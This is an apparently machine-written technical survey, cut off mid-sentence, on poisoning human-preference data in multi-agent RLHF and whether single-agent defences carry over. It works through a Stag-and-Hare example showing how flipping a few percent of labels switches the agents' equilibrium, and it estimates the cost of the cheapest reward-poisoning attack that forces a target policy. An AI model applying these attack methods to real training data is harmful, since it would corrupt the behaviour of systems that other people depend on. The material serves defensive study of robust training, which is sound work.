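# Poisoned human feedback in multi-agent training, and whether single-agent defences carry over

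## Training several agents from human comparisons, and how the data can be poisoned

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way to train an AI agent when nobody can write down a good numerical goal for it. People compare two samples of behaviour and mark the one they prefer. A statistical procedure turns many such comparisons into a reward function, which gives behaviour a numerical score, and the agent learns to act in ways that score highly. Developers of large language models use RLHF to make models follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, and researchers have also applied it to robots and games. Multi-agent RLHF extends the method to several agents that share an environment, such as a fleet of autonomous vehicles or the stations of a production line, where what one agent should do depends on what the others do.

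Both versions depend on the comparisons. Someone who can alter part of them can change the fitted rewards and therefore the behaviour, which is called reward poisoning. Some training methods for a single agent have mathematical guarantees against it. The first systematic work on several agents appeared only in 2026, and it is still partly unknown how well the single-agent defences work in that setting.

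### One agent

Offline RLHF trains an agent from a fixed dataset, without letting it try things out in the environment, which matters where trial runs are expensive or dangerous. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) presented the first single-agent defence with proofs. Its data consists of N triples, each containing two trajectories and a label of +1 or −1 that records which trajectory a person preferred. A trajectory is a record of H steps, and each step pairs a situation (the state) with what the agent did in it (the action). Language models are often a special case with a single step, where the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action.

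To get from labels to rewards one needs a model of how people choose. Most of the theory uses the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring trajectory A to trajectory B depend only on the difference in total reward r:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a labeller choosing between two trajectories with equal rewards picks each 50 percent of the time. If the rewards differ by 1, the labeller picks the better trajectory 73 percent of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95 percent. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by assuming that the labeller perceives each option's reward plus a random error and picks whichever looks larger. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry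 formula. Under this model, people will sometimes mark the worse trajectory by mistake, which will matter for telling poisoned labels from ordinary errors.

Fitting the reward means finding the function under which the observed labels are most probable. The theory usually assumes that reward is linear, meaning that d numbers (features) describe each state and action, and the reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The fit is then a logistic regression whose inputs are the differences between the features of the two trajectories, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The labels carry information only about reward differences, so adding 5 to the reward of every trajectory leaves every predicted label the same. This is harmless, as *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes,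 because a uniform shift does not change which policy is best.

A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The last step of RLHF looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward under the fitted reward function. Mandal and colleagues judge the learned policy by its suboptimality gap, which is the true expected reward of a target policy (normally the best one) minus that of the learned policy. Nobody can compute this gap in practice because the true reward is unknown, but a theorem can still bound it.

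### Several agents, with a label for each

With several agents, the setting becomes a Markov game. At each step, all n agents see the state and act at the same time. The next state and each agent's reward depend on all their actions, and the rewards may differ between agents. A joint policy describes how all the agents act. When n = 1, this is the single-agent problem.

People can compare the behaviour of a group by giving the whole team a single label. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, argue that such labels are error-prone because the evaluator has to judge several roles at once, such as attackers, defenders and supporters in a team battle game. Other methods ask which agent contributed more, which makes little sense when the agents have different jobs. Mu, Luan and colleagues instead give each agent a dedicated expert,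 which may be an automated script, to compare two stretches of play by considering only that agent.

The theoretical work uses the same format. Zhang, Wang and colleagues began it in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and Nika, Mandal and colleagues added an attacker in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026). Each pair of trajectories has n labels, one for each agent, and agent i's label follows the Bradley-Terry formula with that agent's own reward. With two agents, 10,000 pairs therefore have 20,000 labels.

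Fitting the rewards therefore splits into n separate regressions, all on the same pairs of trajectories, and the agents hardly interact at this stage. Their interaction matters when computing a policy. The single-agent approach no longer works there, because "the policy with the highest reward" has no clear meaning for an agent whose reward depends on what the others do. *O-MAPL* (2025), which learns policies more directly from the comparisons without an explicit reward function, gives this interdependence as the reason simply extending single-agent methods is not enough.

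None of this requires honest labels, but most of the work assumes them. Mu and colleagues, for instance, assume that each agent has a reliable teacher whose preferences never contradict one another.

### Equilibria in a game of Stag and Hare

With several agents, an equilibrium replaces "the best policy". A version of the stag hunt, a standard example in game theory, illustrates what an equilibrium does and does not guarantee. In the stag hunt, either of two hunters can catch a hare alone, but catching a stag takes both. In this version, two agents each choose Stag or Hare once. If both choose Stag, each receives 4. An agent that chooses Hare receives 1.9 whatever the other does, and an agent that chooses Stag alone receives 0.

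A labeller's preference between two trajectories depends on which agent's side the labeller takes, so the same pair can get two labels that have little to do with each other. In a comparison of "agent 1 Stag, agent 2 Hare" with "both Hare", agent 1's rewards are 0 and 1.9, so by the Bradley-Terry formula its label favours the first outcome only 13 percent of the time. Agent 2 gets 1.9 from both outcomes, so its label is equally likely to favour either.

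A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent gains by a unilateral deviation, that is, by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. The Nash gap measures how far a joint policy π is from this condition:

Gap(π) = sum over agents i of [ max over π′ᵢ of Vᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π) ]

Vᵢ(π) is the expected total reward of agent i when everyone follows π, and π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of everyone except i. Each bracket is what agent i could gain by its best unilateral deviation. It is never negative, since an agent can always stay put. For the four outcomes of the game:

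| Outcome (agent 1, agent 2) | Pay to each | Total pay | Best gain, agent 1 | Best gain, agent 2 | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, Stag | 4 and 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hare, Hare | 1.9 and 1.9 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stag, Hare | 0 and 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 4 |
| Hare, Stag | 1.9 and 0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 4 |

In the second row, both agents choose Hare. An agent that switched to Stag alone would drop from 1.9 to 0, so neither has a reason to switch. Stag/Stag and Hare/Hare are both Nash equilibria with a gap of exactly zero, yet the total reward is 8 in the first and 3.8 in the second. (In a third equilibrium, each agent chooses Stag with probability 0.475 and also receives 1.9 on average.) The Nash gap can't distinguish these outcomes because it measures only what one agent could gain by switching alone, and moving from Hare/Hare to Stag/Stag requires both to switch.

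*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) defines the gap as the largest gain of any single agent instead of the sum of all agents' gains, which would put the mismatched outcomes at 2.1 rather than 4. The gap is zero for the same policies under both definitions, but the sum tends to grow with the number of agents, which is easy to misread as growing damage.

Nash equilibria are also hard to find. Every finite game has one, but *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games* (2025) notes that computing one even approximately is PPAD-hard, which is strong evidence that no efficient general method exists. Much of the literature therefore uses a weaker concept, the coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). In a CCE, agents may tie their actions to a shared random signal, and no agent gains by committing to another policy before seeing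 the signal.

Suppose a fair coin decides whether both agents play Stag or both play Hare. Each agent's expected payoff is (4 + 1.9) / 2 = 2.95. An agent that always played Stag instead would be matched by the other agent half the time, for an expected payoff of 2. Always playing Hare would yield 1.9. Both are lower than 2.95, so the coin scheme is a CCE, with an expected total payoff of 5.9. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because the agents' choices are not independent.

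Finding a CCE of a one-shot game means solving a linear programme with one inequality for each action of each agent, four in this case. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) shows that agents' average play also approaches a CCE when they follow simple learning rules that leave them with vanishing regret over any fixed action. The equilibrium notions coincide in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but in general a CCE is a weaker guarantee than a Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium is a CCE, so accepting any CCE can only enlarge the set of acceptable outcomes, which still includes both agents playing Hare.

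### What the attacker can do

This literature assumes a strong attacker. Under epsilon-corruption, as Nika and colleagues define it, the attacker sees the whole clean dataset and then arbitrarily rewrites up to a fraction epsilon of the samples, where epsilon is below one half. With 10,000 comparisons and epsilon at 1 percent, that is up to 100 rewritten samples. The defender's algorithm receives a value for epsilon but no information about which samples were rewritten.

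Each sample contains two trajectories and a label for every agent. The attacker can flip one agent's label, flip all of them, or replace the trajectories. The budget counts samples, not labels, so the 100 rewritten samples carry 200 labels with two agents and 1,000 with ten. But no single agent's regression contains more than 1 percent bad data. Whether the extra labels help the attacker therefore depends on what happens when the agents interact, not on the fitting.

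Mandal and colleagues call their model Huber contamination and Nika and colleagues use the term strong contamination, but the two papers study the same attacker, and their results are comparable in that respect. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) gives the strict definition of Huber contamination, a random mixture in which most samples come from the true source and a fixed share come from an outlier distribution that the adversary picks without seeing the sample. The formal definition in Mandal and colleagues instead lets the attacker inspect the data before modifying it.

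### Poison and honest noise

Honest people also produce labels that look wrong, and these make up far more than 1 percent of their labels. If Bradley-Terry labellers judge a pair of trajectories 10,000 times, and the true rewards differ by 1, they pick the worse trajectory about 2,690 times. This does no lasting harm, because the model accounts for such errors. The estimated difference is still near 1, with a typical error of about 0.02.

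If an attacker now flips 100 of the labels that favour the better trajectory, the estimate moves to 0.95. This shift seems modest, but collecting more data would not remove it if the attacker still controlled 1 percent of the data. With a hundred times as many comparisons, the typical random error would shrink to about 0.002, but the estimate would stay at 0.95.

The attacker also chooses which pairs to target. Suppose the 10,000 judgements cover 100 different pairs, judged 100 times each, and the rewards for each pair are estimated independently of the other pairs. If honest labellers split 73 to 27 on a pair, flipping 46 labels reverses the split and changes the estimated reward difference from +1 to −1. With 100 flips, the attacker can reverse two such pairs and leave the other 98 untouched. Random flips at the same rate would change about one label per pair.

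*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran an automatic label checker on five public preference datasets for language models. It flagged 1.44 percent of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58 percent in HelpSteer and 6.09 percent in UltraFeedback, but 38.97 percent in HH-RLHF and 47.77 percent in SHP. A flagged label is not necessarily wrong, and some in the last two datasets may reflect real differences of opinion. Even so, 1 percent of poison would be easy to hide in most of these datasets, because a search for labels that look wrong will mostly turn up labels given in good faith.

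Unintentional errors by human annotators can also resemble deliberate poison more than random noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined how consistent annotators were with themselves in two datasets and found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Errors that lean one way do not average out, so they affect the fitted reward much as poison does.

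Epsilon-corruption also covers systematic errors made without malice, because its definition does not depend on why a sample is bad. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) considers a weaker attacker who can change only labels, and treats human label noise as the special case of an adversary without a strategy. A guarantee that holds for the worst possible corruption of 1 percent of the samples therefore also holds when careless annotators corrupt 1 percent. However, the defender has to set epsilon high enough to include the systematic errors as well as the attack, and the guarantees weaken as epsilon grows. Random disagreement of the kind described by the Bradley-Terry model does not count towards epsilon.

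### Three things "amplify" can mean

Nika and colleagues motivate their work by saying that the strategic complexity of the multi-agent setting "can amplify the impact of such attacks", and they conclude that it is unclear whether single-agent methods extend to it directly. They give algorithms with proven upper bounds on the Nash gap and the CCE gap, and leave experiments for later. The claim about amplification is a motivation rather than a finding, because upper bounds on the damage cannot show that interaction makes an attack worse.

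The word also covers three different claims, and the evidence for one may say little about another.

The same corruption might cause more damage when agents interact. One way to test this is to hold epsilon fixed and compare the loss with one agent to the loss with several, taking into account that the Nash gap sums the gaps of all the agents. If each of ten agents could gain 0.1 by deviating, the Nash gap is 1. That is ten times the suboptimality gap of a lone agent that falls short by 0.1, even though each agent's own gap is the same as the lone agent's. A bound that grows in proportion to n may reflect only this sum.

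Alternatively, the same damage might need less corruption. Testing this means fixing the attacker's goal, such as making a particular agent adopt a particular policy, and counting the samples the attacker must rewrite. If damage grows smoothly with corruption, this claim restates the previous one. The two claims differ if there is a threshold, so that the group behaves normally up to some number of rewritten samples and changes its behaviour altogether just beyond it. A defender then needs to know how many rewritten samples it takes to reach the threshold, because the average damage per sample is of little use.

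The remaining possibility is harm that the usual measure, the Nash gap, does not capture. A single agent with a suboptimality gap of zero does as well as possible, but a Nash gap of zero means only that no agent can do better by changing its own policy alone. If an attack moved the two hunters from Stag to Hare, their total payoff would fall from 8 to 3.8, yet the Nash gap would be zero before and after. Both agents would lose, so this is harm however one weighs their interests against each other. A theorem that guarantees a small Nash gap does not rule out such an attack. The problem does not arise in the single-agent theory, where the gap and the loss are the same quantity. Whether a small amount of poison can cause such a move depends on how the training procedure selects among equilibria.

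### The steps of a robust pipeline

The defences with proofs share a common outline, whether for one agent or several:

1. Coverage check: establish that the data contains enough information about the policies that matter.
2. Reward estimation: fit each agent's reward in a way that limits the pull of corrupted samples.
3. Confidence set: keep every reward function that is still plausible given the data and the assumed epsilon.
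4. Policy computation: choose the policy, or joint policy, that does best under the worst plausible rewards, a rule known as pessimism.

The theorems assume that the clean data has sufficient coverage, but someone training a real group of agents has only the corrupted data to check this with. Reward estimates and confidence sets can be built one agent at a time, much as in the single-agent case. Coverage and policy computation have to account for the other agents, because the data must show what happens when an agent deviates and the policy must be robust to such deviations.

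## Choosing the equilibrium: how a small reward error can switch what the agents do

Any method that trains several agents has to settle on one equilibrium, either by an explicit rule or as a result of how the agents learn. When the data is poisoned, this choice can matter more than the size of the reward error. A small error makes a single agent do only slightly worse than it could, but it may lead a group to a different equilibrium.

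### One agent: an error of δ costs at most 2δ

Suppose the learned reward r̂ of every action is within δ of its true reward r. The agent picks the action â with the highest learned reward, while a* is the action that is really best. Then:

r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − δ ≥ r̂(a*) − δ ≥ r(a*) − 2δ

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step uses the agent's preference for â. So the agent loses at most 2δ, however the attacker produced the error. The same argument works for policies over many time steps if δ limits the error in expected total reward.

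Part of this carries over to several agents. If a joint policy is a Nash equilibrium under the learned rewards, the same chain of inequalities shows that no agent can gain more than 2δ in true reward by deviating alone. The true Nash gap with n agents is therefore at most 2nδ. But a small gap doesn't mean the agents are doing well, as the Stag and Hare game showed without any poison.

### Poisoning the Stag and Hare game

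In the Stag and Hare game, Stag gives a reward of 4 if both agents choose it and 0 otherwise, while Hare always gives 1.9. Suppose an attacker raises both agents' learned reward for Hare from 1.9 to 2.1 and changes nothing else. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the attacker must flip about 2 in every 100 labels that compare an outcome where the agent chose Stag with one where it chose Hare. The error δ is 0.2, so a single agent could lose at most 0.4.

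Both Stag/Stag and Hare/Hare are still Nash equilibria under the learned rewards, so the outcome depends on how the learner picks between them. One standard rule is risk dominance, which in a symmetric two-action game selects the action that does better against a partner who picks each action half the time. Against this partner, Stag earns 4 half the time, or 2 on average. Hare earns 1.9 in the true game and 2.1 in the poisoned one, so the rule selects Stag under the true rewards and Hare under the poisoned ones.

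Both agents then choose Hare, and each receives a true reward of 1.9 instead of 4. Each agent's loss of 2.1 is more than five times the single-agent limit, yet the true Nash gap is still zero.

Agents can reach the risk-dominant equilibrium without deliberately choosing it. Two agents that start by acting at random each face a partner who picks Stag about half the time. If each shifts towards the action with the higher expected reward, both shift towards Hare in the poisoned game. Each agent's partner then picks Stag less often, which increases Hare's advantage.

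The agents stay on Stag as long as the learned reward for Hare is at most 2. An error of 0.09 therefore causes no loss, but an error of 0.11 makes them switch to Hare and lose 2.1 each. If Hare's true reward were 1.99, an error of 0.02 would be enough to make them switch, and each would still lose 2.01. So no fixed multiple of δ bounds the loss under this rule.

A learner that selects the highest-paying equilibrium would stay with Stag here, because 4 is more than 2.1. To make it switch, an attacker would have to make Hare/Hare look better and Stag/Stag look worse by more than 1.05 each, and the resulting loss of 2.1 would be within the single-agent limit. In this game the amplification comes entirely from the selection rule.

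The highest-paying rule can fail in other games, though. In a variant of the true game, an agent choosing Hare receives 3.9 when its partner chooses Stag, perhaps because it has all the hares to itself. Stag/Stag is still an equilibrium, since 4 is more than 3.9. If an attacker raises the 3.9 to 4.1, Hare becomes the better choice whatever the partner does, and Hare/Hare is the only equilibrium left in the learned game. Any learner that requires an exact Nash equilibrium will then choose Hare/Hare, and an error of 0.2 again reduces each agent's true payoff by 2.1.

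The learner can fix this by accepting every joint policy in which no agent appears to gain more than 2δ by deviating, then picking the one with the highest learned total reward. Every true Nash equilibrium passes this test, because a deviation that truly gains nothing can appear to gain at most 2δ. The selected policy's true total reward is therefore at most 2nδ below that of the best true equilibrium, or 2δ per agent on average. No agent can truly gain more than 4δ by deviating from it. In the modified game, Stag/Stag passes because the apparent gain from deviating is 0.1, well below the tolerance of 0.4.

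So interaction doesn't have to amplify small reward errors. But the rule requires a reliable value of δ and a search over joint policies that may take a lot of computation. It also maximises the total, which may favour some agents over others.

### Why exact equilibria jump

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of the instability. Two agents each choose between two actions. They receive 1 each if both choose the first action, b each if both choose the second, and 0 if they differ. Risk dominance and the highest-paying rule both select the first action when b is below 1 and the second when b is above 1. If b moves from 0.999 to 1.001, both agents switch from the first action to the second. The ratio of policy change to payoff change is 1,000 here, and it grows without limit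 as the two values of b approach 1 from either side.

The example shows that behaviour can jump, but this jump barely changes the agents' rewards, since the two equilibria give nearly the same reward where the rule changes its choice. The switch loses much more reward in the Stag and Hare game, because risk dominance doesn't rank equilibria by the rewards they give.

A learner could avoid the jump in this example by always choosing the first action. But no rule that always returns an exact Nash equilibrium can avoid jumps everywhere, and the original Stag and Hare game is enough to prove it. Let the reward for Hare be h and raise it slowly from −1 to 5:

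- Below 0, Stag is better whatever the partner does, so Stag/Stag is the only equilibrium.
- Between 0 and 4 there are three equilibria: Stag/Stag, Hare/Hare, and one where each agent chooses Stag with probability h/4.
- Above 4, Hare/Hare is the only equilibrium.

As h rises, any rule for choosing an equilibrium has to start at Stag/Stag and finish at Hare/Hare. The mixed equilibrium can't connect the two smoothly because it moves in the opposite direction, from near Hare/Hare when h is near 0 to near Stag/Stag when h is near 4. So the rule must jump at some value of h. Risk dominance jumps at h = 2, where each agent loses 2, while the highest-paying rule jumps at h = 4, where they lose nothing.

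In Markov games, a learner can switch equilibria many times, since many algorithms compute an equilibrium at every step of the game from estimated future rewards. Gonzales and colleagues tested such an algorithm on Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where two agents must divide the work of making and delivering soup. The version that computed Nash equilibria learned more slowly and earned less reward than versions that used smoother equilibria. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm choosing equilibria inconsistently from one step or episode to the next, which would disrupt the division of labour. That is plausible, but they don't report a test that isolates this cause.

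### Risk-averse quantal response equilibrium

One proposed remedy uses a different definition of equilibrium. *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024) introduced the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE), which borrows two ideas from behavioural economics. Agents respond noisily, choosing better actions more often but not always, and they are cautious about what their partners will do.

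Each agent i evaluates its policy against an imagined partner. The imagined partner follows some policy p, picked to hurt agent i, but has to pay a penalty D for straying from the real partner's policy π₋ᵢ. In an RQE, every agent's policy πᵢ maximises

min over p of [ rᵢ(πᵢ, p) + D(p, π₋ᵢ) / τ ] + T × entropy(πᵢ)

while the others keep theirs. Here rᵢ(πᵢ, p) is agent i's expected reward against the imagined partner, and entropy measures how random its policy is. A higher T (the temperature) makes the agent act more randomly. A higher τ makes straying cheaper for the imagined partner, so the agent becomes more cautious. The general definition allows other measures of randomness than entropy. As T and τ both approach zero, the condition approaches that of an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

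Noise alone can produce a unique equilibrium. In the Stag and Hare game, an agent whose partner chooses Stag with probability q chooses Stag itself with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(4q − h)/T)). A small rise in q raises this probability by at most 1/T times as much. When T is at least 1, the agents' responses to each other therefore die out, and there is only one equilibrium.

With less noise, the game can still have several equilibria. At T = 0.5 and h = 1.9, the agents can settle on choosing Stag with probability 0.03, 0.45 or 0.98. This is a counterexample to Gonzales and colleagues' claim that noise alone, at any positive level, makes the equilibrium unique in every finite game.

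Caution gives a more general condition for a game to have only one equilibrium. Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, treat two agents and their two imagined partners as a game with four players. Each agent's reward depends on its imagined partner, who tries to minimise it, so the reward terms cancel when the players' incentives are added up, leaving only the penalties and the randomness terms. If these curve strongly enough, the game is "strictly monotone", which roughly means the players' combined incentives push back against any move away from an equilibrium. If there were two equilibria, the incentives at each would have to push back against a move towards the other. Adding these two conditions gives a contradiction, so there can be only one equilibrium.

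In *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026), the same two researchers weakened the requirement. For two standard combinations of penalty and randomness term, the RQE is unique if T₁T₂τ₁τ₂ is greater than 1/16. If both agents have the same T and τ, the condition becomes Tτ > 1/4. The condition doesn't involve the rewards, so when it holds, an attacker who controls only the rewards can't create a second equilibrium for the agents to switch to.

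The attacker can still move the one equilibrium that exists, and the stability bound limits how far. If the incentives push back with strength at least α, Zhang and Mazumdar's 2025 paper shows that

‖π − π′‖ ≤ 2 (√|A₁| + √|A₂|) × δ / α

where π and π′ are the equilibria before and after the rewards change, |A₁| and |A₂| are the numbers of actions, and δ is the largest change in any reward. The left side is the ordinary Euclidean distance between the two lists of action probabilities. Doubling the reward error doubles the permitted policy change, and a tiny error can't produce a large jump.

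### What stability costs in the poisoned game

When each agent has two actions and δ = 0.2, the right side of the bound is 1.13/α. The distance between Stag/Stag and Hare/Hare is 2, so the bound rules out a complete switch only if α is greater than 0.57.

With T = 2, τ = 1 and a penalty D equal to the squared distance between the imagined and the real policy, the conditions in the 2025 paper give α = 1. If both agents change by the same amount, the bound allows each one's probability of choosing Stag to move by 0.57. That is a weak guarantee, but the probability actually falls only from 0.28 to 0.26. The table below compares this result with those of the other rules, including noise without caution. "Pay" is the true reward per agent, with Hare worth 1.9.

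| Rule | Chance of Stag, clean | Chance of Stag, poisoned | Pay, clean | Pay, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-dominant Nash equilibrium | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1.9 |
| Highest-paying Nash equilibrium | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Noise only, T = 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.73 | 1.67 |
| Noise only, T = 2 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| Noise and caution, T = 2, τ = 1 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

The noisy and cautious agents hardly react to the poison, but they earn 1.68 whether or not there is an attack, which is less than the 1.9 that unprotected agents earn after a successful attack. At this setting, each agent's imagined partner never chooses Stag, so hunting stag looks worthless, and the agents do it only because of the noise. The row for T = 1 also shows that a unique equilibrium isn't necessarily stable. There is only one equilibrium before and after the poisoning, but it moves by half the available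 range.

An RQE is generally not a Nash equilibrium of the true game either. Even with clean rewards, an agent in the last row could raise its expected reward from 1.68 to 1.9 by always choosing Hare. The Nash gap is therefore 0.44, compared with zero for both Nash rules. Reducing T and τ brings the outcome closer to a Nash equilibrium but weakens the stability that was the reason for using RQE.

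Gonzales and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a stag hunt on a 9 × 9 grid. The payoffs were 4 each for both hunting stag, 2 for hunting hare and 0 for hunting stag alone. The most cautious agents settled on hare, with team returns near 20, and the least cautious on stag, with returns near 60. When the researchers made partners misbehave at random, the cautious agents kept most of their return while the stag hunters lost much of theirs. (The paper's definition treats larger values of its risk parameter as more cautious, and its experiments treat smaller values that way, so the parameter values themselves are hard to interpret.)

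How much caution lowers performance varies a lot between tasks. In Overcooked, Gonzales and colleagues found that the cautious versions scored about as well with their usual partners as the version with noise alone. When the partner took a fixed action 30 percent of the time, moderately cautious agents kept 60 to 80 percent of their performance, while the less cautious and Nash-based ones kept under 40 percent. Zhang and Mazumdar (2026) tested their cautious method in a pursuit game where two agents chase a third whose policy is fixed. Over five training runs, it averaged 36.7 with a standard deviation of 2.7, against 35.5 and 4.9 for MAPPO, a common multi-agent algorithm. Caution made training more consistent in this game without lowering the average. Stag and Hare is close to the worst case for caution, because the best outcome depends entirely on trusting the partner.

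### Small reward errors and corrupted samples

The experiments above tested misbehaving partners and variation between training runs. Neither they nor the theorems model poisoned data. The stability bound limits how much the policy can change for a given reward error δ. Under epsilon-corruption, an attacker can corrupt only a limited number of samples, but keeping that number small doesn't guarantee a small δ.

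In the earlier example with 100 pairs of trajectories, an attacker with 1 percent of the data could change an estimated reward difference from +1 to −1 on two of them. Since the difference moves by 2, at least one reward must be off by 1 or more. With δ = 1 and α = 1, the stability bound allows a distance of 5.7, but two joint policies can be at most 2 apart, so the bound no longer rules out anything.

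Longer tasks add to the problem. Gonzales and colleagues extend the stability result to Markov games with any number of agents, but their bound on the change in value grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, even in the favourable case. They also leave a constant in the bound unspecified, so one can't use it to check whether an error of 0.2 is tolerable in a particular game. Because the bound is meant to hold at any positive level of noise, it also needs a condition like Zhang and Mazumdar's to exclude cases such as the three equilibria at T = 0.5.

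A defence that uses RQE therefore still needs a reward estimator that keeps δ small when part of the data is corrupt, as does one that uses the tolerant highest-paying rule. When it can be computed, that rule is the better choice for agents that will reliably do what they were trained to do, because it directly limits the loss of reward. RQE is more attractive when partners may also misbehave after training, or when computing the best equilibrium is infeasible. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi showed that a class of RQEs is computationally tractable in all Markov games with a fixed number of steps, but their sample guarantees assume that the learner can query a simulator, which the offline setting doesn't allow.

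### Risk-sensitive preference games for a single language model

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of equilibrium directly to human preferences. The method trains one language model, although it sounds like multi-agent RLHF. It builds on Nash learning from human feedback, in which two policies answer the same prompt and each receives the probability that a judge prefers its answer. The two probabilities add up to 1. A penalty of strength β keeps both policies near a reference model. The two sides face identical problems, so the equilibrium is symmetric, and developers can find it by training a single model against itself.

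The risk-sensitive version changes how a policy's answers score against the opponent's. For example, it can average the chance of winning over only the quarter of the opponent's answers that are hardest to beat, rather than over all of them. Horwitz and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is still unique and symmetric, so this doesn't require training a second model.

They also prove a limit on how much the policies can change when the risk-adjusted preference scores change. Let μ be β minus a term for how much the risk adjustment distorts the game, and suppose μ is positive. If the scores change by at most c, the KL divergence between the old and new policies (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) is at most (c/μ)². For example, if μ = 0.5 and the scores change by at most 0.05, the KL divergence is at most 0.01.

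This result comes closer to a guarantee against corrupted samples, because the paper also considers what happens when someone replaces one sample in the dataset. If one replacement changes the preference scores by at most ζ, 100 replacements change them by at most 100ζ. According to Horwitz and colleagues, ζ can shrink like 1/n for simple convex models, where n is the number of samples, but typically only like 1/√n for deep networks. Leaving out constants, replacing 100 samples out of 10,000 could move the scores by up to 0.01 in the first case and up to 1 in the second. Preference probabilities range from 0 to 1, so the limit for deep networks is useless with that many corrupted samples.

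None of this protects a group of agents from the switch from Stag to Hare. In a two-player zero-sum game, a given player's payoff is the same at every Nash equilibrium, so neither player loses anything when play moves from one to another. The hunters lose so much because both want an outcome that neither can reach alone. The game between policies is also used only for training. It produces one model, which has no partner to coordinate with, and the data contains one set of preferences instead of a separate set for each agent.

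Horwitz and colleagues tested their method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with labels for both helpfulness and harm. They counted a win only when an answer was both preferred and safer than the opponent's. On the worst eighth of 100 randomly chosen prompts, the best risk-sensitive model won 37.1 percent of the time and its risk-neutral counterpart 27.1 percent, with standard deviations of 9.5 and 12.3 points. On prompts involving the most severe harms, the figures were 60.9 and 57.2 percent, and some other risk-sensitive settings did slightly worse than the risk-neutral model. They didn't corrupt any labels in these tests, so the gains are evidence of better performance on difficult prompts, not of resistance to poisoning.

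## Estimating the cost of poisoning every agent's rewards

A small reward error was enough to cause the switch from Stag to Hare, but only because the learner's rule for choosing between equilibria was vulnerable to it. An attacker who doesn't know the agents' rule can try to leave them only one equilibrium, which requires more poisoning. Researchers have worked out how much more for attacks on numerical rewards, but only partly for attacks on human comparisons.

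### Making one action best whatever the others do

*Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) considers an outsider who gets hold of a log of past play before the agents learn from it. Each entry contains the state, every agent's action and a numerical reward for each agent. The outsider can change only the rewards, and wants the agents to learn a particular joint policy, the target. The cost of the attack is the sum of the absolute changes, so raising ten rewards by 0.5 each has a cost of 5.

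The attack makes the target a dominant strategy equilibrium, in which each agent's action is its best choice whatever the others do. This is stricter than a Nash equilibrium. Hare/Hare, for example, is a Nash equilibrium but not a dominant strategy equilibrium, because an agent whose partner chooses Stag does better with Stag.

Wu and colleagues require the target action to win by at least a small margin ι, whatever the other agents do. The attacker then only has to assume that agents avoid actions that are always worse than some other action. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, use the same assumption for a benevolent outsider who promises payments. Promising to raise a lone stag hunter's reward from 0 to 2 would make Stag dominant. Both agents would then hunt stag, so the outsider would never have to pay. When someone edits a log, however, every changed entry counts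 toward the cost of the attack.

Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Game Changer Problem* that strict dominance also removes every other Nash or coarse correlated equilibrium. A learner that computes an exact equilibrium therefore ends up at the target under any selection rule. The tolerant rule from the previous section still limits the loss, but only if its δ is large enough to cover the attacker's changes.

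Suppose the log contains 100 records of each of the four outcomes in Stag and Hare. Hare already earns more than Stag against a partner who chooses Hare, so to make Hare dominant, the attacker only has to close the gap of 2.1 between Stag (4) and Hare (1.9) against a partner who chooses Stag. This costs 210 per agent, or 420 in total, plus the margin. If the learners use risk dominance, the attacker only needs to raise the average reward for Hare from 1.9 to just over 2, at a total cost of 40. Not knowing the selection rule therefore raises the cost of the attack about tenfold.

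### Why the cheapest attack is easy to compute

Finding the cheapest attack is a linear programme, which means minimising a linear cost under linear constraints. In a one-step game, the simplest learner estimates the reward of a joint action by averaging the logged rewards, and an average is linear in its entries. Dominance is a list of linear inequalities on these averages:

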